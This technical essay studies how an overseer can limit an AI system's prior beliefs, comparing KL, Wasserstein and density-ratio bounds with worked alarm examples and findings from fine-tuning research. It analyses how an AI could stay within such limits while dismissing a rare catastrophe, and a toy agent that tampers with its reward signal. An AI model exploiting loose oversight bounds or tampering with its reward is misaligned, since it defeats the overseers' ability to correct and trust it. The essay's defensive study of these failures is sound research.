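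Let L(h) be the loss if hypothesis h is true, and let C be the radius of the ball. Nature wants the distribution A with the highest expected loss, subject to KL(A‖S) ≤ C. We can first replace the limit with a price of κ per nat, so that Nature maximises

E_A[L] − κ × KL(A‖S)

Now define a tilted distribution T, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss:

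T(h) = s(h) × exp(L(h)/κ) / N, where N = Σ s(h) × exp(L(h)/κ)

Solving this for L(h) and substituting the result into Nature's objective gives

E_A[L] − κ × KL(A‖S) = κ ln N − κ × KL(A‖T)

The first term on the right does not depend on A. The second is zero when A equals T and negative otherwise, so Nature's best choice is T.

To return from a price to a radius, note that the last equation gives E_A[L] ≤ κ ln N + κC for every A in the ball, whatever κ is. Each price therefore yields a ceiling on the worst case, and the lowest ceiling is exact:

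worst expected loss = minimum over κ of (κ ln N + κC)

This is the dual problem, which is attractive because the search runs over one number, however many hypotheses there are. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) proves a version of it that holds for both discrete and continuous reference distributions.

In the running example, let the loss be the harm score (0, 1 or 100) and C be 0.01 nats. The minimum is at a κ of about 47, and the worst prior gives the three scores probabilities of 0.892, 0.100 and 0.008. Expected harm is 0.915 under the worst prior and 0.199 under the sanctioned prior. An action whose benefit is worth 0.5 units of harm would therefore pass under the sanctioned prior but fail under the worst prior.

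Even a very small ball can matter. Watson and Holmes show that, as the tilt increases, the worst-case loss initially rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss, so for small radii the rise is roughly proportional to the square root of the radius. In the example, a radius of 0.0001 nats raises expected harm from 0.199 to 0.247. The same effect appears in Watson and Holmes's fictitious decision about whether to fund a vaccine. Keeping the status quo had a slightly lower expected loss, but its losses varied more, and a very small ball was enough to make vaccination the better choice in the worst case. For a sense of scale, radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 nats in their analysis of breast cancer screening corresponded to reassigning 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability.

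Watson and Holmes also offer a uniqueness argument for KL. Suppose losses add up across data points. An analyst can tilt the reference using all the data at once, or tilt it using half the data and then tilt that new reference using the other half. Adapting a result by Bissiri and co-authors, they prove that KL is the only divergence in a broad family for which the two methods always agree. The proof requires a function whose value for a product is the sum of its values for the factors, and only the logarithm has this property. The theorem seems to have limited relevance for an overseer, because it assumes a fixed penalty per nat rather than a fixed radius, and an overseer who checks a prior once doesn't need to chain such calculations together.

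Giacomini and colleagues prefer fixing a radius to fixing a penalty on divergence, because with a fixed penalty the size of the implied ball of priors depends on the loss function and grows with the stakes. An overseer who wants the same set of priors to be acceptable whatever the AI is deciding should also fix the radius.

### Balls around the prior itself

Watson and Holmes centre their ball on the planner's current beliefs, which are usually a posterior. With the previous section's better monitor, the sanctioned posterior for catastrophe after an alarm is 0.346, and a ball of 0.01 nats around it allows values from 0.28 to 0.41. But an overseer who sanctions a prior has to centre the ball on that prior, and evidence can then enlarge small differences from it.

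Ho works out this case. The worst prior is again a tilted one, but the tilt now depends on the likelihood as well:

a(h) ∝ s(h) × exp[λ × likelihood(h) × (g(h) − target)]

Here g(h) is the quantity the analyst cares about, and the target is its posterior average under the worst prior. When the target is the probability of catastrophe, g is 1 for the catastrophe hypothesis and 0 for the others. The formula includes the likelihood because changing the prior on a hypothesis that the data have nearly ruled out uses up KL while barely moving the posterior. Hansen and Sargent's original formula omits the likelihood because in it Nature acts before the data arrive.

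With a radius of 0.01 nats, Ho's formula gives a worst prior of about 0.901, 0.091 and 0.008, which makes the posterior for catastrophe 0.816. Almost all the extra probability comes from "mildly harmful", as it did with total variation. The refinement matters little here, since shrinking both rivals in proportion would give a posterior of 0.813. The lowest posterior in the range is zero, because Q lies well inside the ball.

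Ho designed the method for models with dozens of parameters, where trying every alternative prior is hopeless. In one illustration of what simpler checks can miss, he builds two small models whose posteriors have the same mean (0.942) and standard deviation (0.485) and look almost identical on a graph. In one of them, the likelihood has a second peak that the prior suppresses. Within a radius of 1.25 nats, the lowest posterior mean is 0.224 for the ordinary model and 0.002 for the one with the hidden peak. A standard local check, which covers only infinitesimal changes to the prior mean, gives both models the same sensitivity.

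Ho's main application uses a well-known model of the US economy by Smets and Wouters to study how output responds to a change in monetary policy. An earlier local analysis had found that the answer depended little on the prior. Ho finds that only the upper end of the error band is very sensitive to the prior, and that the prior on how slowly wages adjust matters most. An overseer could likewise use the method to learn which part of a sanctioned prior needs the most care.

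Giacomini and colleagues object to putting the KL ball around the whole prior. Some priors in it may fit the data very badly, so a wide range of posteriors may reflect poor fit rather than a real lack of information. They prefer to keep the prior fixed for quantities that data can determine, and to put a KL ball only around the part that concerns quantities no amount of data can determine. In a simple market model, for instance, data on wages and employment confine the responsiveness of labour supply to an interval, but beliefs about where it lies within that interval always depend on the prior. Every prior in their class assigns the data the same probability, so the range of posteriors cannot come from poor fit.

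This is a good point about econometrics, but it has less force in the alarm example. Ho suggests checking the ratio of the evidence's probability under the worst prior to its probability under the original. For the prior that yields 0.816, the ratio is 3.4, so the alarm was more probable under that prior than under the sanctioned one. For Q it is 0.65, which is not a severe misfit. The split does suggest that an overseer should be strictest about hypotheses that no monitor can distinguish, because the AI's odds between them will stay where they started.

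*Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"* (Bonhomme, 2019) notes that the worst case over a large class of priors can be uninformative, and that this is a reason to centre the class on a benchmark. A range of 0 to 0.816 suggests that centring is not enough when the hypothesis of interest is rare.

### The same formula in fine-tuning

The first section gave the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Its derivation is the tilting argument again, with reward r in place of loss, the base policy π₀ in place of the reference, and the penalty β as the price per nat. If π* is the base policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by its total Z, then for any policy π

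E_π[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

and the best choice is π = π*. An agent that maximises reward under a KL penalty thus solves the same problem as Hansen and Sargent's Nature.

Bayes' rule has this form too. If the "loss" is the log of the likelihood and the weight on the KL penalty is 1, tilting the prior gives the ordinary posterior. Korbak and Perez base their Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training on this parallel. They add that training pulls the policy towards π*, which makes it a form of variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior that is too complex to compute.

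They point out that reinforcement learning without the KL term ends in the collapse described earlier, while generative distributional control, which minimises a KL divergence to a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to reinforcement learning with the KL penalty. They conclude that the usual recipe succeeds because of the KL term rather than because it maximises reward. They concede that their account does not explain some findings, such as the 2022 result from Bai and co-authors that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL from the base policy. The square-root rule for small radii has the same shape and may be part of the explanation, though it holds only near the base policy.

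In the tampering example, KL divergence prevents the tampering that total variation allowed. With the same base policy and flawed rewards, and β at 0.5, the best policy asks for help 11% of the time, does the task properly 89% of the time and still never tampers. Average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.73, more than the 0.66 that the agent earned by tampering under a total variation limit of 0.05. This result depends on the base policy giving tampering a probability of exactly zero, which a base policy learned from data rarely does.

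β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence, so it does not fix how far the policy moves. In this example, the best policy is 0.10 nats from the base. If the designers double every reward and keep β the same, the distance grows to 0.23 nats.

The Bayesian reading also shows why an overseer should not apply a KL limit on starting beliefs to later ones. A reasoner who starts with exactly the sanctioned prior and updates correctly on an alarm from the better monitor ends up 2.1 nats from that prior. A system that had to stay within 0.01 nats of the sanctioned prior at all times could not learn from the alarm.

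### What KL to a base model tracks and prevents

Experiments on fine-tuned models give some idea of what a small KL guarantees in practice. They concern policies, and most measure KL on one set of inputs and look for side effects on another.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some models learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. They had also moved less far from the base model in KL, apparently because reinforcement learning reweights texts the model already produces instead of pulling the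 model towards texts from another source.

To find out which measure best tracks forgetting, the team used a toy problem that they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on the clothing as training went on. For each candidate measure, they fitted a curve that predicts the amount of forgetting from that measure, and recorded R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

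| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Best measure of change in the weights | 0.58 |

The team then found the correct labelling of the digits that was closest in KL to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that the distance matters more than the training method.

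The link between KL and forgetting is looser in language models than in the toy setting. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes 0.96 for their finding, but that is the toy figure. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) tested the same relation on other models and tasks, estimating KL from 100 examples. It found a correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. So KL seems to be a useful but rough guide to side effects. The skills that Shenfeld and colleagues tested include factual knowledge, so a model with a small KL probably keeps most of what it would say about the world. But an average over thousands of questions would not reveal a change in its estimate of one rare hazard.

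Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used a penalty on KL divergence from the original model to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave badly on unrelated questions. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four such datasets, with and without the penalty. Another language model judged the answers, and the figures are the percentages it judged misaligned, each from a single run.

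| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Narrow task, no penalty | Narrow task, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the general misbehaviour, although it applied only to the narrow training data. It also held back the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, whether good or bad. In one harmless test, the team swapped the meanings of the arithmetic operators and asked the model to simplify expressions under the new rules. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. Yet on questions in Faroese, where the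 original model scored zero, the penalised model reached 45% and the unpenalised one 42%, so it is hard to predict which new tasks a KL penalty will block.

Two other findings weaken the case for KL as a safeguard. Mixing in a small amount of well-chosen ordinary data did as well as the KL penalty or better on the general questions in all four cases, and it did not block the swapped operators. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo et al. (2026), where a little further training without the penalty brought back the general misalignment.

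### Which way round

All the limits above put the trained system first in the KL divergence and the reference second. This order makes sense for policies, because the limit then rules out actions that the base policy never takes but lets the new policy drop rare ones with little increase in the divergence. Losing a rare habit is usually less worrying than acquiring a new one, though some rare habits, such as asking for help, might be worth keeping.

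Beliefs call for the opposite direction, KL(sanctioned‖AI), because KL(AI‖sanctioned) barely penalises an AI for ruling out an unlikely hypothesis. An AI can give zero probability to a hypothesis whose sanctioned probability is s with a KL(AI‖sanctioned) of only −ln(1 − s), which is about s when s is small. Ignoring a one-in-a-billion catastrophe therefore takes about a billionth of a nat. This does little harm in robust control, where Nature is modelled as an adversary that raises the loss and so shifts probability towards the catastrophe. An overseer also has to guard against shifts towards optimism. Within 0.01 nats of the sanctioned prior, the most optimistic prior drops the catastrophe almost entirely, moves more than a third of the "mildly harmful" probability to "harmless", and cuts expected harm from 0.199 to 0.062.

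A defender of KL can reply that the overseer should swap the arguments. The usual rationale for the order supports this. Watson and Holmes put the distribution that might be true first and the approximation second, so that KL measures how much is lost by relying on the approximation. An overseer who trusts the sanctioned prior more than the AI's would therefore put the sanctioned prior first. KL(sanctioned‖AI) is infinite for Q because, if the sanctioned prior is right, a catastrophe will eventually occur and prove Q wrong. With the arguments swapped, the worst case no longer has a closed form, but Watson and Holmes show that standard numerical methods can find it.

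The swap prevents the AI from assigning the catastrophe a probability of zero, but it helps less than one might expect. The catastrophe's term still has a weight of only 0.001, so the AI's probability can fall very far before the total divergence reaches 0.01 nats.

| Quantity held to 0.01 nats | Lowest prior probability of catastrophe | Posterior for catastrophe after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| KL(AI‖sanctioned) | 0 | 0 to 0.816 |
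| KL(sanctioned‖AI) | 1 in 60 million | 0.000009 to 0.880 |
| Sum of the two | 1 in 22 million | 0.00002 to 0.774 |

An AI that gives the catastrophe a probability of one in 60 million will, for practical purposes, ignore the alarm just as an AI with beliefs Q would. Adding the two directions, the usual way to make KL symmetric, changes the figures but not the conclusion. It also makes the divergence infinite if the AI gives any probability to a hypothesis the overseer left out. This is a drawback because an AI should be able to take seriously a hazard its overseer missed.

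Limiting KL(sanctioned‖AI) to a tighter radius of about 0.0002 nats does keep the AI's probability of catastrophe between half and about 1.76 times the sanctioned figure. But the radius has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest hazard on the list, as it did for total variation, and it also applies to the common hypotheses. At 0.0002 nats, the AI could move only about 0.6 of a percentage point between "harmless" and "mildly harmful", where the overseer may have no reason to be so strict.

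## The case for Wasserstein distance

The tight KL limit was too strict about moving probability between "harmless" and "mildly harmful" because KL, like total variation, doesn't account for how far apart hypotheses are. Wasserstein distance (W1) does, so moving probability to a nearby hypothesis adds less to the distance than moving the same amount to a remote one.

### Near and distant hypotheses

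Moving 0.01 of probability from a harm score of 1 to a score of 2 gives a W1 distance of 0.01, while moving it to a score of 100 gives 0.99. This gives the AI more room for minor disagreements. Each of the limits below keeps the AI's probability of catastrophe at or above about half the sanctioned figure.

| Limit | Radius | Largest shift between "harmless" and "mildly harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.0005 | 0.05 percentage points |
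| KL(sanctioned‖AI) | 0.0002 nats | about 0.6 percentage points |
| W1 | 0.0495 | 4.95 percentage points |

A contamination class with ε at 0.05 gives the AI similar room to adjust its beliefs and sets a higher minimum for the catastrophe's probability, but it also lets the AI raise that probability about fiftyfold, whereas the W1 limit lets the AI raise it by only half.

W1 also works when an AI describes the same worry in finer detail. Suppose the AI replaces the single catastrophe with two, scored 90 and 110, and gives each a probability of 0.0005. Expected harm doesn't change, but TV is 0.001, the same as for Q, the AI that dropped the catastrophe altogether. KL is infinite in both orders, and the smallest ε is 1. W1 is 0.01, a tenth of its value for Q.

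### Priors with nothing in common

Suppose the overseer is certain that a component fails 1.0% of the time, and the AI is certain that the figure is 1.1%. Each prior is a point mass, with all its probability on one hypothesis. TV is 1 and KL is infinite, as they would be if the AI were certain the figure was 90%. W1 is 0.1 percentage points. It shrinks to zero as the two figures converge, which Sprungk considers its main advantage.

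Few real priors are this sharp, but the same mismatch arises when one prior is discrete and the other is continuous. Suppose an overseer builds a sanctioned prior from the recorded costs of past accidents, giving probability only to the exact amounts in the records. A continuous prior gives each of those amounts zero probability, so TV is 1 however well the two priors match. Similarly, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a KL ball around a finite sample never contains a continuous true distribution, but a large enough W1 ball does.

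The problem is worst for priors over functions. In Sprungk's model problem, an analyst wants to know the conductivity of an underground layer at every point but has measurements from only a few boreholes. The unknown is a function, and a common prior for it is Gaussian. Under such a prior, the function is a sum of infinitely many fixed shapes, each multiplied by an independent random weight that follows a bell curve.

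Say the AI's weights have standard deviations 1% larger than the overseer's. Each weight adds about 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence, so 10,000 weights add 1 nat and infinitely many make it infinite. TV is then 1, because anyone who saw a complete function could work out the scale of its weights and so identify its prior. Sprungk notes that this happens in the Matérn family, a standard set of Gaussian priors, whenever two priors differ in scale. A computer handles only finitely many weights, so KL stays finite in practice, but its value depends on the resolution of the calculation.

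For Gaussian priors there is an exact formula for W2, a relative of W1 that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. If the two priors use the same shapes, with standard deviations σᵢ and τᵢ, it reduces to

W2² = (distance between the means)² + Σ (σᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here the means agree and each standard deviation differs by 1%, so W2 is 1% of the square root of the overseer's total variance. W1 is never larger than W2, so it is small too.

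### What the dual form promises

The link between W1 and expected values, mentioned in the first section, is called the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, and it is the most useful fact about W1 for an overseer:

W1(A, S) = the largest value of E_A[f] − E_S[f] over all functions f with slope at most 1

A function has slope at most 1 if its values at any two hypotheses differ by no more than the distance between them.

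No such function f can change in expected value by more than W1 between S and A. Each move in a plan for turning S into A shifts some probability m from h to h′, which changes the expected value of f by m × (f(h′) − f(h)). This is at most m × the distance from h to h′. The total change is therefore no larger than the sum of m × distance over all the moves in any plan, and W1 is the smallest such sum.

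The harder part is to show that some function reaches W1. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) prove this with two price functions in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. We can picture a carrier who buys probability at price g where it starts and sells it at price f where it is needed, marking it up by no more than the cost of transport. By linear programming duality, the carrier's highest possible profit equals the lowest possible total transport cost. When the cost of transport between two points is the distance between them, the best selling price at each point is the minimum, over all starting points, of g plus the distance from the starting point. For each starting point, this sum is a function with slope at most 1, so the minimum also has slope at most 1. The best buying price then equals the selling price, which leaves a single function f.

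With a W1 limit of 0.1, the AI's expected harm must lie within 0.1 of the sanctioned figure. The same bound applies to any loss that changes by at most one unit per unit of harm, including losses the overseer has not yet specified. For example, a compensation fund might pay for all harm above a score of 10, or pay in full up to a cap of 50. Both payouts meet this condition, so the AI's estimate of either one is within 0.1 of the overseer's.

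This also limits how bad the AI's decisions can be. Suppose every available action has a loss with slope at most 1, and the AI picks the action with the lowest expected loss under its own prior. The AI and the overseer disagree by at most 0.1 about each action's expected loss, so the AI's choice is at most 0.2 worse than the best one under the overseer's prior. The guarantee applies only to decisions the AI makes before it sees any evidence.

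### Computing the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation is the study of decisions that do best under the worst distribution in some set. Hansen and Sargent's game against Nature is an example with a KL ball. For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive a dual problem that also involves a search over one number:

worst expected loss = minimum over λ ≥ 0 of ( λr + Σ s(h) × max over h′ of [L(h′) − λ × d(h, h′)] )

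Here d is the distance between hypotheses and λ is the penalty for moving one unit of probability by one unit of distance. For each value of λ, Nature moves each piece of the sanctioned prior's probability to the hypothesis where the loss minus the transport penalty is greatest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn centre their ball on a sample of data, but the same formula works for any prior over a finite list of hypotheses.

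Suppose the loss is the harm score and r is 0.1. When λ is above 1, the penalty for moving probability exceeds the harm added, so none moves, and when λ is below 1, all the probability moves to catastrophe. The minimum is at λ = 1, which gives 0.199 + 0.1 = 0.299. Kuhn and colleagues state the general rule that the worst expected loss is at most the original expected loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. They report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other prediction models.

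If the loss is 1 when a bad event happens and 0 otherwise, the formula also gives the highest probability of that event. For the catastrophe, the best multiplier is 1/99 and the highest probability is 0.00201, about twice the sanctioned figure. When outcomes lie on a continuous scale, the inner maximum is over infinitely many points, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for many common losses the problem still reduces to a finite convex program, which standard software can solve. Earlier methods needed a lot of computation and could miss the true worst case.

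Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation*, put a Wasserstein ball around a prior. A statistician picks a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from a noisy measurement. An adversary then picks the prior and the noise distribution from separate W2 balls to maximise the average squared error. If both balls are centred on normal distributions, the best rule is a linear function of the measurement plus a constant, the worst prior is also normal, and solving a convex program gives both.

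To see how the radius matters, suppose the central prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise also has standard deviation 1, and only the prior is in doubt. At radius 0, the statistician is an ordinary Bayesian and estimates half the measured value. At radius 0.5, the worst prior has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the estimate rises to 69% of the measured value. As the radius grows, the statistician relies less on the prior, and the estimate approaches the measurement. This method limits the average error over all possible measurements, so it does not bound the posterior after any particular one.

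*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies an investor who does not know the average growth rate of stock prices, starts with a prior over it, and updates as prices come in. An adversary chooses the prior once, from a Wasserstein ball, and the investor then learns normally. Much of robust control instead lets the adversary distort the model at every moment, and the distortions accumulate. In tests on simulated and real data, the strategies that guard against a single choice of prior were less pessimistic than those that guard against repeated distortion.

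The arrangement is much the same when an overseer limits an AI's starting prior and then lets the AI update freely. But learning makes the worst case harder to compute, because the value of the investor's best strategy is not a simple average over the prior. The usual methods therefore fail, and Blanchet and colleagues have to approximate the worst prior for small radii.

W1 is easy to compute on a single scale. But Kuhn and colleagues report that computing W2 between a continuous distribution and one with only two points can be #P-hard, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist.

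### Wasserstein limits on language models

Na, Na and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to policies in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. In their example, a model has to name what is in a picture of a small cat. If the base policy favours the word "cat", a policy that favours "kitten" should count as closer than one that favours "table", but KL is infinite for both. Their method replaces the KL penalty with a smoothed Wasserstein distance between the two policies' next-token distributions. The distance between tokens comes from the base model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens.

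They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, and asked GPT-4 to compare its answers with those of a model trained with the KL penalty. The Wasserstein version won 61% of comparisons on summaries and 62% on dialogue. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it won 53% on summaries. These gains are modest, come from 50 prompts sampled five times, and reflect the quality of the text rather than its safety. Embeddings could be a poor guide to safety, because "increase" and "decrease" occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings, but swapping them in a dosing instruction could kill someone.

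A metric based on consequences could do more for safety. Under a TV limit of 0.05, the agent in the earlier example shifted the full 0.05 of probability to tampering with its reward. Suppose the designers instead set a W1 limit of 0.05, and put asking for help and doing the task properly 1 apart and tampering 100 from both. The agent can then shift 0.05 of probability from asking for help to doing the task properly, which raises the average reward by 0.03. It could shift only 0.0005 to tampering, which would raise the average reward by 0.0004, so it does not tamper. However, designers who can identify tampering well enough to place it 100 away could probably forbid it.

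### Choosing the metric

Wasserstein distance requires someone to decide how far apart the hypotheses are. If the overseer measures harm in dollars, moving a given amount of probability from a loss of one million to a loss of one billion adds 999 times as much to the distance as moving it from one million to two million. If the overseer uses the logarithm of dollars, it adds about ten times as much. The choice of scale is a judgement about how much worse one disaster is than another, and it cannot be determined from the data.

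A defender of W1 can reply that TV depends on a metric too. TV equals W1 when every pair of different hypotheses is 1 apart, so an overseer who uses TV has in effect decided that mild harm is as far from "harmless" as catastrophe is. It seems better to choose the metric openly, but the measured distance can depend heavily on that choice.

With the better monitor from the earlier sections, the sanctioned posterior for catastrophe after an alarm is 0.346. The table shows the range over a W1 ball of radius 0.1 for three ways of scoring the catastrophe.

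| Harm score of the catastrophe | Posterior for catastrophe after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.87 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 to 0.50 |

At the original score of 100, the AI has to take any extra probability for the catastrophe from hypotheses at least 99 units away. A radius of 0.1 therefore lets it move at most 0.1/99, or about 0.001, which raises the prior probability from 0.001 to 0.002 and the posterior to 0.52. This upper limit on the posterior is much lower than the limit of about 0.86 for a TV or contamination radius of 0.01.

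The lower end is zero because a radius of 0.1 admits Q. Deleting a hypothesis shifts the beliefs by a Wasserstein distance equal to the hypothesis's sanctioned probability times its distance to the nearest alternative. To prevent the deletion of a one-in-a-billion catastrophe at the same radius, the overseer would therefore have to score it above 100 million.

A defender could argue that this is correct, because a hazard that adds little to expected harm should use up little of the radius. That is reasonable if the AI acts on its prior alone. But the alarm is a thousand times as likely under catastrophe as under "harmless", so a hazard that barely matters before the alarm can account for most of the expected harm afterwards, unless the AI has deleted it from its prior.

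### Jumps and misleading neighbours

The dual form gives no bound for a loss that jumps. Suppose a tank holds at pressures up to 100 and bursts above that, and the overseer is certain that the pressure is exactly 100. However small a radius the overseer sets, an AI within it can be certain that the pressure is slightly above 100 and so expect the tank to burst. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use an example of this form to show that the worst-case loss need not approach the original loss as the radius shrinks to zero.

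A similar failure occurs when the loss grows with the square of the harm and the harm has no upper limit. An AI can move r/D of probability from zero harm to a harm of D, which is a Wasserstein distance of r. This adds r × D to the expected loss, which grows without limit as D increases. An overseer can avoid this by capping the harm scale, but a jump in the loss at a threshold remains a problem wherever the sanctioned prior puts much probability close to that threshold.

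Another difficulty is that two hypotheses can be close in harm but predict very different data. "Harmless" and "mildly harmful" are one unit apart, but the monitor raises an alarm ten times as often for mild harm. This is why the range is still wide when the catastrophe has a score of 1,000. The AI can move 0.1 of probability from "harmless" to "mildly harmful", which makes mild harm a likelier explanation for the alarm and lowers the posterior for catastrophe to 0.26. Moving nearly all the "mildly harmful" probability to "harmless" raises it to 0.50. Neither change alters the prior probability of catastrophe. Sprungk's guarantee that priors close in W1 lead to posteriors close in W1 therefore requires the likelihood to vary smoothly with distance.

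An overseer who knows which monitors the AI will use could increase the distance between "harmless" and "mildly harmful" to, say, 10. The bound on expected harm would still hold, but at a radius of 0.1 the AI could then move only one percentage point of probability between them instead of ten. That would remove much of the room for minor disagreement that made W1 attractive.

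## The case for bounding ratios of probabilities

A Wasserstein limit on the prior keeps the AI's expected harm close to the overseer's only until the AI starts to learn. The density-ratio class sets a limit that still holds afterwards, by keeping the AI's odds between any two hypotheses within a factor k of the sanctioned odds. DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced the class in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (1981), and some statisticians still call it an interval of measures.

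### Why evidence leaves k unchanged

Dividing Bayes' rule for one hypothesis by Bayes' rule for another removes Z:

posterior(h) / posterior(h′) = [prior(h) / prior(h′)] × [likelihood(h) / likelihood(h′)]

If the AI and the overseer see the same evidence and agree on the likelihoods, they multiply their odds by the same number. Suppose the AI's prior odds of catastrophe against "harmless" are twice the overseer's. An alarm from the better monitor multiplies both odds by a thousand, so the AI's are still twice the overseer's. The same is true for every pair of hypotheses, so k does not change. If the evidence rules out a hypothesis, k can only stay the same or fall, because fewer pairs remain.

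The argument also works in reverse. As long as no likelihood is zero, every posterior within a factor k of the sanctioned posterior comes from a prior within a factor k of the sanctioned prior. The possible posteriors therefore form exactly the density-ratio class with the same k, now centred on the sanctioned posterior. If p is the sanctioned probability of an event at any stage of learning, the AI's probability lies between

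lowest = p / (p + k(1 − p)) and highest = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The table below gives the range for catastrophe when k is 2. The last row assumes that, under each hypothesis, a second alarm is independent of the first.

| Evidence | Sanctioned probability of catastrophe | Range with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.0020 |
| One alarm | 0.346 | 0.209 to 0.514 |
| Two alarms | 0.989 | 0.979 to 0.995 |

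Before the alarm, the prior that reaches 0.514 is 0.001 from the sanctioned prior in TV, and the smallest ε is also 0.001. After the alarm, the TV is 0.168 and the smallest ε is 0.257. An overseer who uses either measure therefore has to restate the limit after each observation, and the new limit depends on what the AI observed.

A limit on k needs no such revision. The first section gave a ceiling of 0.17 on TV when k is 2, and that ceiling also applies to every posterior, so no series of alarms can move the AI's probability of any event further than that from the overseer's. If the AI should halt when the probability of catastrophe exceeds one half, any k below 1.89 ensures that it continues after one alarm, as it would under the sanctioned prior. An auditor can also recover the k of a system's original prior after the system has learned from known evidence, by comparing its posterior with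 the sanctioned posterior.

All of this depends on shared likelihoods. If the AI overstates the strength of each alarm by 10%, ten alarms multiply the discrepancy in odds by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. k could then grow from 2 in the prior to 5.2 in the posterior.

### Wasserman's theorem

The class is also preserved under marginalisation, which means adding up probabilities over details that no longer matter. Suppose the overseer and the AI divide catastrophe into the same set of causes, and the AI's probability for each cause is between c and 2c times the sanctioned one, with the same constant c throughout. Then the AI's total probability of catastrophe is also between c and 2c times the sanctioned total. Merging hypotheses can hide a disagreement, such as whether software or hardware is the likelier cause, but it cannot increase k.

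As Wang and colleagues describe it, Larry Wasserman's theorem in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors* (1992) shows that the density-ratio class is the only class of densities closed under both Bayesian updating and marginalisation. "Closed" means that updating or marginalising a density-ratio class gives another density-ratio class, usually with different upper and lower curves. Wang and colleagues require the area under the lower curve to be positive and the area under the upper curve to be finite.

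A simple alternative shows why the theorem needs both properties. An overseer might limit the AI's odds only between neighbours on the harm scale, again to a factor of 2. This limit still holds after updating, because the discrepancy for each pair stays fixed. But an AI could double the odds of mild harm against "harmless" and double the odds of catastrophe against mild harm. If the overseer then merges the two lesser hypotheses into "no catastrophe", the AI's odds of catastrophe are 3.6 times the sanctioned odds, which exceeds the limit.

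Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, found that dilation also depends on the shape of the class. Dilation occurs when the range of probabilities for an event widens whatever the result of an experiment. In their example, someone flips a coin twice. Each flip is fair, but nobody knows whether the second depends on the first. Before the flips, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half. After the first flip, it could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever side came up.

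Neighbourhoods around a precise prior can have the same problem. If the sanctioned prior treats the two flips as fair and independent, a contamination class with ε = 0.1 puts the probability of heads on the second flip between 0.45 and 0.55. Once the first flip is known, the range widens to between 0.41 and 0.59, whether it landed heads or tails. A density-ratio class with k = 1.22 gives a range of 0.45 to 0.55 both before and after the first flip is known.

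Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among neighbourhoods of the uniform prior on a scale from 0 to 1, only density-ratio classes are immune to dilation. The proof covers closed, convex sets of bounded densities, of any size, in which rearranging a density's values along the scale always gives another member of the set. But they also show that the immunity disappears if the analyst adds coin flips with exactly known probabilities, independent of everything else. They advise robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation yet, but not to dismiss it either. For an AI, dilation widens the range an overseer can infer from the limit alone, not the AI's own beliefs, because the AI has a single prior. An overseer who relies on that range would want a monitor's report to narrow it at least some of the time.

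### Ratio limits in data privacy

Statistical agencies already use a limit of almost the same form when they publish summaries of confidential records with random noise added. Under pure differential privacy, altering one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^b, where b is the "privacy loss budget" the agency has chosen. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect its publications from the 2020 census.

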